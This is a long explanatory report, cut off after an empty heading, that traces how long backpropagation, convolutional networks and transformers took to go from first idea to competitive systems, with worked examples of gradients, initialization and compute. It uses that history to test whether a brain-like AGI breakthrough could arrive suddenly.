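# How long machine learning ideas take to become working systems, and what that implies for a brain-like AI breakthrough

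## The idea, the working system and the time between them

Machine learning builds programs that improve at a task by adjusting to data. Most of its successful methods existed in a weak form before they beat the alternatives, and the time between the two has varied widely. The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, set records in machine translation in the same 2017 paper that introduced it. The convolutional network, a design for images, dates from 1980 but did not win over computer vision researchers until 2012.

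That spread bears on a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The human brain runs some learning algorithm, and nobody has worked out what it is. If someone did, a program built on it might work well within weeks, or it might need years of tuning first. Brain-like AGI is the usual name for a hypothetical general AI whose learning algorithm works on the same principles as the brain's. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects it to go from seeming irrelevant to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain, within about two years at most. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* introduces Byrnes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher. His view is a minority one, and many of his critics expect the last stretch to require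 a great many fixes over a long time, as in the rest of machine learning.

### One small network

A small neural network can read handwritten digits from pictures that are 8-by-8 grids of grey dots. Each dot is one number, so the network has 64 inputs, which feed 32 units in a middle layer. Each unit multiplies each input by a separate weight, adds the products and one extra number (a bias), and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Ten output units, one for each digit, multiply and add in the same way, and the digit with the largest output is the answer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The middle layer has 64 × 32 + 32 = 2,080 of them and the output layer has 32 × 10 + 10 = 330, for a total of 2,410.

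Training is the process that sets those 2,410 numbers. The weights start out random, so the first answers are no better than chance. For each picture in a training set, the program computes the outputs and compares them with the correct digit. The comparison yields a loss, a number that is large when the answer is badly wrong. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if a given parameter rose slightly. The program moves every parameter *w* a small step the other way:

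*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss and η is the learning rate. If the gradient for some weight is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.05. After tens of thousands of such steps, a network like this one classifies most images of digits correctly, including images that weren't in its training data.

Someone has to choose the learning rate, η, before training. If it is 10, the same weight jumps by 5, far past any useful value, and if it is a millionth, the network is still close to guessing after 100,000 steps. Settings that are chosen before training and that the data do not alter, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, are called hyperparameters.

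The architecture is the arrangement of units and connections. In the digit network every input feeds every middle unit, but an engineer could instead connect each middle unit to only a 3-by-3 patch of the picture. Initialization, the choice of starting values, also matters. If all the weights started out equal, the 32 middle units would compute the same number, receive the same gradient and stay identical, so the network could do no more than one with a single middle unit. Initialization is part of the training recipe, which covers everything about training except architecture and data. The recipe also includes the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into steps), the schedule by which the learning rate changes during a run, and regularization (measures that keep a network from merely memorizing its examples).

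Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A network like this needs roughly six FLOP per parameter for each example. If the program shows it 5,000 pictures 20 times each, it sees 100,000 examples, and training takes 6 × 2,410 × 100,000, or about 1.4 billion FLOP, which a present-day laptop can do in seconds. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 14 million billion times as much.

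Tuning is the search for hyperparameters and recipes that work well. Suppose an engineer tries every combination of five learning rates, four scales for the initial weights and three schedules, which makes 60 runs. On an old machine that performed a million operations a second, one run would take 24 minutes and the whole search a day. For a network that needed ten thousand times as much computation to train, the same search would take 27 years, so the engineer would try one or two settings without knowing whether others would work better.

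### Learning within a run and across designs

Those 60 runs contain two loops. In the inner loop, the parameters change within a single run. In the outer loop, the engineer compares finished runs and picks better settings for the next ones. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) describes the general form, in which the inner loop stores and processes information during one episode of a task and the outer loop improves that process over many episodes.

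Biology has the same nesting. Each brain learns within its lifetime, while evolution searches over brain designs across generations and has made that learning more efficient. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) gives the example of place cells, neurons that tend to fire when an animal is in one particular spot. The tendency to form these cells is innate, but an animal has to learn the map of any given burrow or maze from experience.

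Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult's ways of thinking to the trained model. Engineers therefore have the role that evolution had. His *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022) adds that the learning parts of the brain have innate architectures and hyperparameters, plus billions or trillions of adjustable parameters that start out random. In the digit network, the 2,410 parameters correspond to what the animal would have to learn, and the learning rate and wiring to what its genome would supply.

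People also compare evolution to the training run itself, with a second, faster learner emerging inside the trained network. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes and disputes this comparison. The question of tuning needs only the comparison between evolution and engineers, and even that is loose, because engineers have some understanding of what they are adjusting, while evolution had none. As Byrnes points out, people have invented and written the well-known learning algorithms themselves and left automated search to adjust a handful of settings.

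### The argument under test

With that vocabulary, the case against a sudden breakthrough fits in four steps:

1. The brain learns efficiently partly because evolution tuned it.
2. An algorithm copied from the brain would arrive without that tuning.
3. Tuning a new learning algorithm takes engineers years.
4. So a sudden breakthrough to powerful brain-like AGI is unlikely.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) makes the closest published argument to step 3. It holds that evolved expectations about the world explain part of why people learn from so few examples, and that engineers would have to supply a substitute. But it mostly considers how much compute that would take, whereas step 3 is about how many years it would take.

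Step 1 has some experimental support. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) combined simulated natural selection with ordinary learning in artificial networks. They found that further training could then bring the networks rapidly to optimal performance, so selection can tune a learner. It is harder to tell how much of the human advantage came about that way, and Byrnes thinks the cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random values.

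Step 2 looks less secure. Someone who works out the brain's algorithm may also be able to read many of its settings from the brain, and Byrnes expects the enormous literature on the brain's details to help engineers who get stuck. But *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) questions whether anyone will manage to reverse-engineer the brain's inductive biases by hand, given the brain's complexity. Inductive biases are the built-in leanings that steer a learner toward some solutions over others.

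The sharpest disagreement is over step 3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that a simple core does not imply quick development. He argued that a 30-page guide could convey much of what makes modern language models work, yet they still took many years of research to develop. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes two schools of thought. One holds that people working on a machine learning method get close to its efficiency ceiling very quickly, given the data and hardware they have. The other holds that there are a great many improvements to find, which take thousands of person-years and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes generally sides with the first school, but he calls the record of language models fairly weak evidence either way.

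History provides a direct test of step 3, because people have tuned new learning algorithms many times and the dates are recorded. It also provides a test of part of step 2, because the early papers report how well each idea worked before it was refined. It provides almost no evidence about step 1, which is a question for neuroscience and evolutionary biology.

Step 4 follows only if people can see the tuning happen. Suppose a few researchers spend ten years on a method that nobody else cares about, and then it improves enormously in six months. Steps 1 to 3 could all be true and the breakthrough would still come as a shock. Byrnes's forecast is roughly like this, with most of the work done before the new method does anything that language models cannot. A single figure for how long an idea took therefore won't settle the argument.

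### Where the clock starts and stops

Any single figure for the delay is unreliable because it depends on which start and end dates are chosen. The transformer has at least two plausible start dates. In 2014, researchers added attention, a way of weighting the words of a source sentence by relevance, to an older kind of translation network. In 2017, others built a network on attention and dropped the older components. There are even more plausible dates for when the idea became a working system.

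| The clock stops at | Years from 2014 | Years from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017: records in translation | 3 | 0 |
| 2018: first language models pretrained on large amounts of text with transformers | 4 | 1 |
| 2020: GPT-3, which handled many tasks from a few examples | 6 | 3 |
| 2022: a correction to the balance between model size and data | 8 | 5 |

A writer can report that an idea took zero years or eight, depending on whether they want it to look fast or slow, without misstating a date. Published forecasts also differ in where they start counting. Byrnes starts language models in 2018 and counts five years to GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) starts in 2017, nine years back, and applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the expected wait ahead equals the time already elapsed, to predict nine more years until an advance of the same size. With Byrnes's starting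 date, the same rule would give eight. The starting date can also make a much larger difference. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes says deep learning took "maybe 7 years" to grow up, from the image network AlexNet in 2012 to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. But AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that was already 32 years old, so starting from the design would add 32 years to the count.

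In this report, the core insight is the first public statement of the idea that later systems kept. For the transformer, that is the attention-only network, published in 2017. A system is competitive once it matches or beats the best rival method on a task that people outside the group working on the idea care about. The first interval, or maturation time, runs from the core insight to the first competitive result. The second interval runs from that result to a much stronger system, such as a broadly useful or superhuman one. By these definitions, the transformer's first interval is zero and its second is three years if GPT-3 marks the end.

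Step 4 depends on a long second interval, in which outsiders can see a working system for years before it becomes powerful. A long first interval is not enough, because it can pass with hardly anyone watching.

### Four causes of delay

A long interval still does not prove that tuning was slow. Whether a brain-like algorithm would face the same delay as a past idea depends on what caused that delay. An algorithm found tomorrow would not have to wait for the first large data centers, because they already exist, but researchers would still have to do any tuning it needed.

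Suppose nobody had a working digit network in 1985. If a modern engineer could get it working on the same machine and the same pictures by changing the learning rate and the initial weights, the missing ingredient was tuning. If the 1985 program, unaltered, did well on a faster computer, the missing ingredient was compute. If the laboratory had 200 labelled pictures and the network needed 5,000, it was data. It is also possible that the network would have worked in 1985, but nobody ran it because nobody was interested or believed it could work. This last cause leaves the fewest traces, but it does occur. Byrnes recalls that all of deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012.

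In practice the causes overlap, and tuning and compute are the hardest to separate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute that a given capability requires, through better algorithms or data. A change's compute efficiency gain is the factor by which it cuts that requirement. If a new recipe trains the digit network to the same accuracy with 0.7 billion FLOP instead of 1.4 billion, the gain is 2.

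The factor can change as networks grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements to the pretraining of language models were scale-dependent, meaning that they helped more at larger quantities of compute. Such an improvement can look pointless until it is tried on a large machine. Byrnes describes a hypothetical case in which the transformer is *N* times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at the scale of 2018, and 10*N* times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Some ways of measuring progress would then show a tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm. Someone who saw only the totals could easily attribute the improvement to seven years of gradual refinement.

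The opposite confusion is also possible. The mistake about model size and data that researchers corrected in 2022 was a tuning mistake by ordinary standards. Byrnes suggests that it lasted so long because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and because exposing it took a series of very large runs.

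## Backpropagation: from 1970 to deep networks that trained reliably

Backpropagation calculates the gradient for every weight in a network. A program could find the digit network's gradients without it by nudging each of the 2,410 parameters in turn and rerunning the network to see how much the loss changed, but that would take 2,411 runs for every picture. Backpropagation gets the same gradients from a single run and one sweep back through the layers. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, shows that computing the gradient takes only a few times as much work as the original calculation, however many parameters there are.

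### The backward pass

The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden (middle) unit and one output unit, joined by two weights. Networks of the 1980s usually passed each unit's sum *s* through the sigmoid function, σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the input is 1, the first weight, *w*₁, is 1, the second, *w*₂, is 2, there are no biases, and the correct output is 0.

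The forward pass goes from input to loss:

1. The hidden unit's sum is 1 × 1 = 1, so its output is σ(1) = 0.731.
2. The output unit's sum is 2 × 0.731 = 1.462, so its output is σ(1.462) = 0.812.
3. The loss is half the squared error, ½ × 0.812² = 0.330.

The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies rates of change along a path. A sigmoid with output σ has slope σ(1 − σ), so the program can calculate the slope from outputs it already has.

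4. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 0.812 − 0 = 0.812.
5. The output unit's slope is 0.812 × 0.188 = 0.153, so the loss changes with that unit's sum at a rate of 0.812 × 0.153 = 0.124.
6. Multiplying by the hidden unit's output gives the gradient for *w*₂, 0.124 × 0.731 = 0.091.
7. Multiplying 0.124 by *w*₂ instead gives 0.248, the rate at which the loss changes with the hidden unit's output.
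8. The hidden unit's slope is 0.197 and the input is 1, so the gradient for *w*₁ is 0.248 × 0.197 × 1 = 0.049.

With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 0.951 and 1.909, and the output falls from 0.812 to 0.799, closer to 0. If a hidden unit feeds several units above it, step 7 adds up their contributions. In a deeper network, the program repeats steps 7 and 8 for each layer, from the top down.

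### From Linnainmaa's thesis to the 1986 paper

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described this backward sweep in his master's thesis in 1970. He wanted to know how the rounding error at each step of a long calculation would affect the final result, which is mathematically the same as asking how each weight affects the loss. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa didn't present the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, published some of the results in English only in 1976, and got little response until the late 1980s. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) notes that the thesis included FORTRAN code but did not refer to neural networks. Control engineers had been using closely related methods since the early 1960s.

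Paul Werbos came to backpropagation as a Harvard student who wanted to train networks with several layers. Most researchers then modelled a neuron as a switch that is either on or off. A switch has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so the backward sweep would multiply everything by zero. According to interviews collected in *backstory of backpropagation*, Werbos replaced the switch around 1971 with a continuous function made of straight pieces. By his account, his thesis committee first doubted that the method would work and later called it too trivial for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis used the method to fit a statistical model of nationalism and political assimilation. This showed that it could fit a model to real data, but the thesis included only a preliminary discussion of neural networks. He described an application to neural networks in 1981 and published it in 1982.

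At about the same time, the psychologist David Rumelhart rediscovered the method and told Geoffrey Hinton about it. Hinton objected that it would get stuck in local minima, settings from which every small step makes the loss worse. In his lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton recalls that they tried it on one problem and dropped it because it didn't work very well. When he went back to the same problem in 1985, it worked pretty well.

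Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed that hidden units could learn useful features on their own. One network learned to tell whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical, using two hidden units and 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows. A second network learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, expressed as 104 facts such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer". After training on 100 of the facts, it got the other four right. One of its hidden units learned to distinguish the two nationalities and another the generations, although the input labelled neither. These were toy problems, and the paper did not compare backpropagation with a rival method on a practical task.

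Lack of interest, rather than lack of computing power, delayed this demonstration until 16 years after Linnainmaa's thesis. By the rule of six operations per parameter per example, the symmetry network, with 17 parameters, took about 9 million operations to train, and the family-tree network, with 630, took just under 600 million. At 100,000 operations a second, which large computers of 1970 could exceed, the first would have finished in a minute and a half and the second in about an hour and a half. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who had declined to support Werbos, later said that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow. He may have been right about useful applications, but they were fast enough for a convincing demonstration.

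### Why more layers made training worse

In practice, extra layers slowed training, even though they should let a network build complicated features out of simple ones. In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, Plaut and Hinton (1987) trained networks to memorize ten pairs of random binary strings. Networks with one hidden layer needed 100 sweeps on average, those with two needed 160, and those with four needed 373.

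The worked example shows the reason. Its gradient for *w*₁ was the product 0.812 × 0.153 × 2 × 0.197 × 1, and each further layer would multiply it by another slope and another weight. A sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, reached when the unit's output is 0.5. If the weights are about 1, a chain of ten layers passes back at most 0.25¹⁰ of the signal, or about one millionth. Most units have smaller slopes. A unit with an output of 0.95 has a slope of 0.0475, and ten of those in a row pass back less than a ten-trillionth. The weights in the bottom layers therefore hardly change from their random starting values, and the top layers have to learn from whatever the bottom layers produce.

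This is the vanishing gradient problem, which Sepp Hochreiter analysed in 1991. His memory cell for networks that read sequences was one answer to it. Larger weights only partly solve it. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25, but large weights also push units' outputs towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. In real networks the signal also travels along many paths, so the right size for a weight depends on how many units each layer has.

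By the late 1990s most machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes a 2018 interview in which Hinton blames the support vector machine, which learns only one layer of weights on top of fixed features. It did better than backpropagation at reading handwritten digits, a task that had been a showpiece for neural networks. Deep networks were hard to train, though convolutional networks, such as Yann LeCun's digit reader of 1989, were an exception.

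### The repairs

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh revived deep networks with layer-wise pretraining. As Hinton describes it in *How to do backpropagation in a brain*, the first hidden layer learns features from which it can reconstruct the pixels. The second layer treats those features as pixels and learns features of them, and so on up the network. Each layer learns from the one directly below it, so no signal has to cross the whole stack. Backpropagation then adjusts a network that already responds to the structure of the images.

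Four years later, Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, asked what had been going wrong without pretraining. A common habit was to draw each starting weight at random between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of units in the layer below. They worked out that, with layers of equal width and units whose slope is near 1, this cuts the variance of the backward signal to a third at every layer. After ten layers the typical signal is 243 times smaller. Their replacement draws the weights from the range

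±√6 / √(*n* + *m*)

where *m* is the number of units in the layer above. For two layers of 1,000 units, the limit rises from 0.032 to 0.055. The whole repair amounts to multiplying the starting weights by about 1.7.

Glorot and Bengio also compared sigmoid units with hyperbolic tangent (tanh) units, which have the same S shape but run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. They suggest that early in training, when the lower layers produce nothing useful, the network reduces their influence by pushing the top hidden layer's outputs towards 0. Tanh is steepest at an output of 0, but the sigmoid is nearly flat there, so learning stalls. Their sigmoid networks with five hidden layers never recovered.

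| Network with five hidden layers | Error on overlapping shapes | Error on handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, usual starting weights | 82.6% | 2.21% |
| Tanh, usual starting weights | 27.2% | 1.76% |
| Tanh, rescaled starting weights | 15.6% | 1.64% |

The shapes task has nine possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong about 89% of the time, and the sigmoid network did hardly better. On digits, the same choices made far less difference.

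Rectified linear units, which the digit network uses in its middle layer, are simpler still. Their slope is 1 when the sum is positive, so a chain of active units doesn't shrink the signal, though a unit with a negative sum passes nothing back. Vinod Nair and Hinton promoted them in 2010, and in 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio used them to train deep networks well without pretraining.

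Apart from pretraining, which adds a stage of learning, each of these repairs is a change to a single setting that anyone could have tried in 1986. Rescaling the starting weights changes one number per layer, and switching to tanh or rectified units changes one function. Rumelhart and colleagues had written that any function with a bounded derivative would work. In 1971 Werbos had used functions made of straight-line pieces, which are closely related to the rectified unit.

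Researchers at the time were also working on roughly the right problems. Plaut and Hinton found that widening a hidden layer from 10 units to 100 increased the number of sweeps needed for learning from 212 to 531. When they divided the learning rate for each weight by the number of inputs to the unit it fed, the wide network needed only 121. Nineteen years before pretraining became popular, they also suspected that backpropagation would work best after a stage of learning without labels.

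But in 1986 it would have been hard to see how much the repairs would help. Glorot and Bengio trained networks with about 5 million weights and chose each learning rate by the results after 5 million updates of ten examples each. One such run takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 48 years at a million operations a second. A tiny network would have shown the shrinking signal with very little computation, but it would not have shown that fixing it was the way to beat other methods on real images.

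### Plain networks on graphics processors

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested how much computing power alone could improve digit recognition. They used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images on which increasingly elaborate methods had held the record for years. Their networks used ordinary layers and backpropagation, without convolution or pretraining. A graphics processor, a chip designed for drawing images, made training 40 times faster.

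They trained five networks with two to nine hidden layers. The best had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights, and misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous best was 0.39%. A difference of four images is too small to prove that the plain network was better, but it had at least matched the specialized methods. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported an error rate of 0.31%, achieved by combining several such networks.

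The best single network took 114.5 hours to train, and would have taken more than six months at a fortieth of the speed. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that each network needed over 10¹⁵ weight updates, which would take more than 30 years at a million updates a second. They concluded that better hardware may matter more than better algorithms.

Their own training method complicates that conclusion. Before every pass through the training set, they stretched, rotated and warped all the images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. These distortions had already helped earlier record holders, and they supplied the data that a network with 12 million weights needs. The starting weights and units had also changed since 1986. Rumelhart and colleagues had used sigmoids and, for the symmetry task, weights between −0.3 and 0.3, while Cireşan and colleagues used a scaled tanh and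 weights between −0.05 and 0.05. For every layer of their best network except the small output layer, Glorot and Bengio's formula gives limits between 0.037 and 0.063, so the "plain" network already started with weights of about the right size.

A cleaner test would have run the 1986 settings on the 2010 hardware. Glorot and Bengio's comparison is the nearest substitute, and its results depended on the task. On digits, the sigmoid network made about a third more errors than the best tanh network, which suggests that computing power and data could have largely compensated for poor tuning. But on the overlapping shapes, the sigmoid network failed almost completely despite the long training. In his lecture, Hinton similarly blames both resources and settings: computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and the initial weights were typically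 too small.

Plain deep networks thus took 40 years from Linnainmaa's thesis to become competitive, or 24 from the 1986 paper. The part that looks like tuning took only about five years, from the revival of interest in 2006 to the point at which rescaled weights and rectified units made pretraining optional. That figure is rough, because the researchers had faster computers than their predecessors and two decades of practical experience to draw on, including the scaled tanh that LeCun and others had recommended in 1998. MNIST is also an easy test, with small, centred images in ten classes, and success on it did not establish that the same approach would work on photographs.

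## Convolutional networks: from 1980 to the ImageNet result of 2012

A plain network that has learned to detect a vertical stroke in one corner of a picture can't detect the same stroke in another corner, because each part of the picture has its own weights. A convolutional network uses the same weights everywhere. These networks avoided many of the problems that plain deep networks had, and by 1996 one was reading cheques in American banks.

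### One filter for the whole picture

In the digit network from the opening example, every middle unit receives all 64 dots of the picture, whereas each unit in a convolutional layer receives only a small patch. A 3-by-3 patch fits into an 8-by-8 picture in 6 × 6 = 36 positions, so the layer has 36 units, which all share the same nine weights and one bias. The nine weights are called a filter. The 36 outputs are called a feature map, which shows where the picture matches the filter.

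If every row of the filter is −1, 0, 1, the products sum to 0 on a patch of uniform grey. They sum to 3 on a patch whose right-hand column is 1 and whose other dots are 0. This filter detects vertical edges, and if the whole picture moves one dot to the right, the response moves with it. Backpropagation can learn the filter, so nobody has to design it. Each shared weight gets 36 gradients, one for each position, and the program adds them up.

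Connecting 36 units to all 64 inputs would take 64 × 36 + 36 = 2,340 parameters instead of ten, and the saving grows with the size of the picture. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, the network in the cheque reader. Its first layer has 4,704 units in six feature maps but only 156 parameters. With full connections to its 32-by-32 input, it would have 4.8 million. A fully connected network could in principle learn the same filters, but it would have to learn each one again at every location, which would take a very large number of examples. Convolution is an inductive bias that engineers put in by hand, and it reduces the number of examples the network needs.

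LeNet-5 also has subsampling layers, which average each 2-by-2 block of a feature map, halving its height and width and making the recorded positions of features less precise. A handwritten 7 has a stroke ending at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and another stroke ending at the bottom. Their exact positions vary from writer to writer, so recording them precisely hurts recognition more than it helps.

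### From the neocognitron to bank cheques

Kunihiko Fukushima, a Japanese engineer, published the design in 1980 as the neocognitron. He took the alternation of filters and subsampling from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual system of cats, in which some cells respond to an edge at one location and others respond to it anywhere nearby. The neocognitron could recognize handwritten characters, but it had no training method that adjusted all the layers together towards the right answer. LeCun and colleagues write that no such method was available then, although Linnainmaa and Werbos had already described one that had not reached the people who built neural networks.

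Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories combined the two ideas. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) describes a single network that handles the whole task, from the image of a character to its classification. The digits came from the US Postal Service. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, there were 7,291 images for training and 2,007 for testing, some of them illegible even to people. The network had 9,760 parameters, trained for three days on a Sun workstation and misclassified 5% of the test digits. A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), reported an error rate of 1% when the system could reject about 9% of the digits as too uncertain.

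In 1980 Fukushima lacked backpropagation, and perhaps a few thousand labelled digits. Computing power does not explain the nine years between his network and LeCun's. The 1989 network has about 64,000 connections, and training took about six operations per connection for each picture. For 167,693 pictures, counting repeats, that comes to about 64 billion operations, which a large computer of 1970 could have finished in a week or so.

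Turning the digit reader into a product took another six or seven years. Banks considered automatic reading worthwhile once a machine could read half of all cheques with less than 1% errors and leave the rest to staff. LeCun and colleagues built a system in which LeNet-5 recognized single characters, while other modules found the amount on the cheque, cut it into characters and ruled out impossible sums. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly with the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement to a bigger network with more training data, better use of the rules for writing amounts, and the ease of adjusting the system's many hand-coded parts, so much of the gain came from engineering around the network.

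An independent test in 1995 found the system better than the other commercial cheque readers, and several US banks used it from June 1996. LeCun and colleagues say in one passage that it read millions of cheques a day and in another that it read millions a month. Convolutional networks were competitive by 1995, 15 years after the neocognitron and six years after the first results on postal digits.

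### ImageNet and AlexNet

The cheque reader did not start a rush to convolutional networks. One reason is that other methods were almost as good at digits. LeCun kept a public table of error rates on MNIST, and *Datasets* reproduces the version of February 1999:

| Method | Error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Plain network, 300 hidden units | 4.7% |
| Plain network, trained on distorted copies as well | 3.6% |
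| Support vector machine | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, trained on distorted copies as well | 0.8% |
| Best support vector machine, also with distorted copies | 0.8% |
| Several smaller LeNets combined, also with distorted copies | 0.7% |

Convolution cut the errors of a plain network by a factor of five. But in 1999 a support vector machine could match that accuracy, and it had a tidier theory and was easier to train. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) note in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* that for decades people mostly applied convolutional networks to limited categories such as digits, faces and pedestrians.

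ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2009, provided a much broader task. It had about 5,000 categories, with some 600 images in each. The team found candidate pictures through search engines and the photo site Flickr. Over several years, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, checked whether each picture matched its label. A yearly contest began in 2010. Its main task used 1,000 of the categories, including 118 dog breeds, and about 1.2 million training images, 165 times as many as LeCun had in 1989. The usual score was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses.

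Fast hardware arrived at about the same time. Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and their colleagues had matched the MNIST record with plain networks on graphics processors. In 2011 they ran convolutional networks on the same kind of chip and won a contest for recognizing German road signs, making fewer mistakes than human volunteers. But road signs were another narrow task, with 43 classes, and programming graphics processors then required detailed knowledge of how the chips worked.

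*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network now known as AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged several networks, some of which had also trained on the wider ImageNet collection, but a single network had an error of about 18%. That network had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters, and it trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. It used rectified units, randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images, and dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

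Apart from its size, AlexNet was recognizably the network of 1989. It took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, nearly eight million times as many as the postal network. LeCun's workstation averaged about 250,000 operations a second during its three-day run, and at that speed AlexNet would have needed more than 60,000 years. Adjusting learning rates could not have closed that gap. Peter Norvig gave up on neural networks in the 1980s for lack of computing power. Liu's *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* quotes him as ranking computing power first among the causes of their later success, followed by data and then by small changes such as dropout and a different squashing function.

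The time convolutional networks took to mature can reasonably be measured from either of two starting points. From the neocognitron, they took 15 years to beat commercial rivals at reading cheques and 32 to win at general object recognition. From LeCun's first trained network, the figures are six and 23 years. Only the last three years came after the release of ImageNet, and the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross's claim that datasets set the pace of AI rests on short lags like this one.

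The 17 years between the two successes also bear on whether people would see a breakthrough coming. LeCun's group had published the working system and banks were running it, but few outsiders took this as a sign that the same design would dominate computer vision once computers were faster. The scale of the 2012 result surprised many outsiders.

### Re-running the 1989 network

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network and tested how much 33 years of research could improve it. His experiment is the closest in the record to separating the effect of tuning from the effects of compute and data, because he could change one while holding the others roughly fixed.

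The replica was not exact. Karpathy could not find the original images, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and used the same number of images for training and testing as the original had. He had to guess the scale of the starting weights and some of the connections between layers, which LeCun's group had not fully described, and he used ordinary gradient descent instead of their more elaborate optimizer. The replica misclassified 82 of its 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. It trained in about 90 seconds on a laptop, about 3,000 times as fast as the original had on the workstation.

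He then added modern methods one at a time:

| Version | Training images | Test mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| Modern loss function | 7,291 | 87 |
| The same, plus a modern optimizer | 7,291 | 72 |
| The same, plus randomly shifted images | 7,291 | 43 |
| The same, plus dropout and rectified units | 7,291 | 32 |
| Replica with more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the modern methods with more data | 50,000 | 24 |

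With the new loss function, the network classified all its training images correctly but did slightly worse on the test digits, so it was memorizing the training images. Most of the later gains came from preventing this. Shifting each image by up to one pixel removed 29 mistakes, more than any other step. Dropout accounted for most of the last improvement, since switching the original network to rectified units had hardly helped.

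Altogether, the new recipe removed 61% of the mistakes without any new images, while using seven times as much data with the old recipe removed 34%. With the new recipe, the extra data removed only eight more mistakes, because shifting the images had already supplied some of the variety that more images would have added.

Both routes would have taken much more computing time in 1989. The modern recipe needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23, which would have lengthened the run from three days to nearly 12. With the larger dataset, the replica made 100 passes through 50,000 images. That is 30 times as many image presentations as in the original run, and would have taken about three months on LeCun's workstation.

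Karpathy could also test most changes within minutes, and he knew in advance which ones were likely to work. His re-run therefore shows how much improvement was available in 1989, but not how long LeCun's group would have taken to find it. By 1998 the group had found some of it, such as training on distorted digits.

After the last of these changes, a few more tricks did little, and a tiny transformer of about the same size did worse than the convolutional network. Karpathy concluded that further progress would have required a bigger network and so a bigger computer. In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he also recalls that better algorithms alone roughly halved the error, and that going further took more data and longer training. This partly supports Byrnes's view that researchers soon get close to the best a method can do with the data and hardware they have. The 1989 network made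 about two and a half times as many mistakes as it needed to with its data and hardware, but avoiding those extra mistakes would only have made it a better digit reader.

### How much tuning added after 2012

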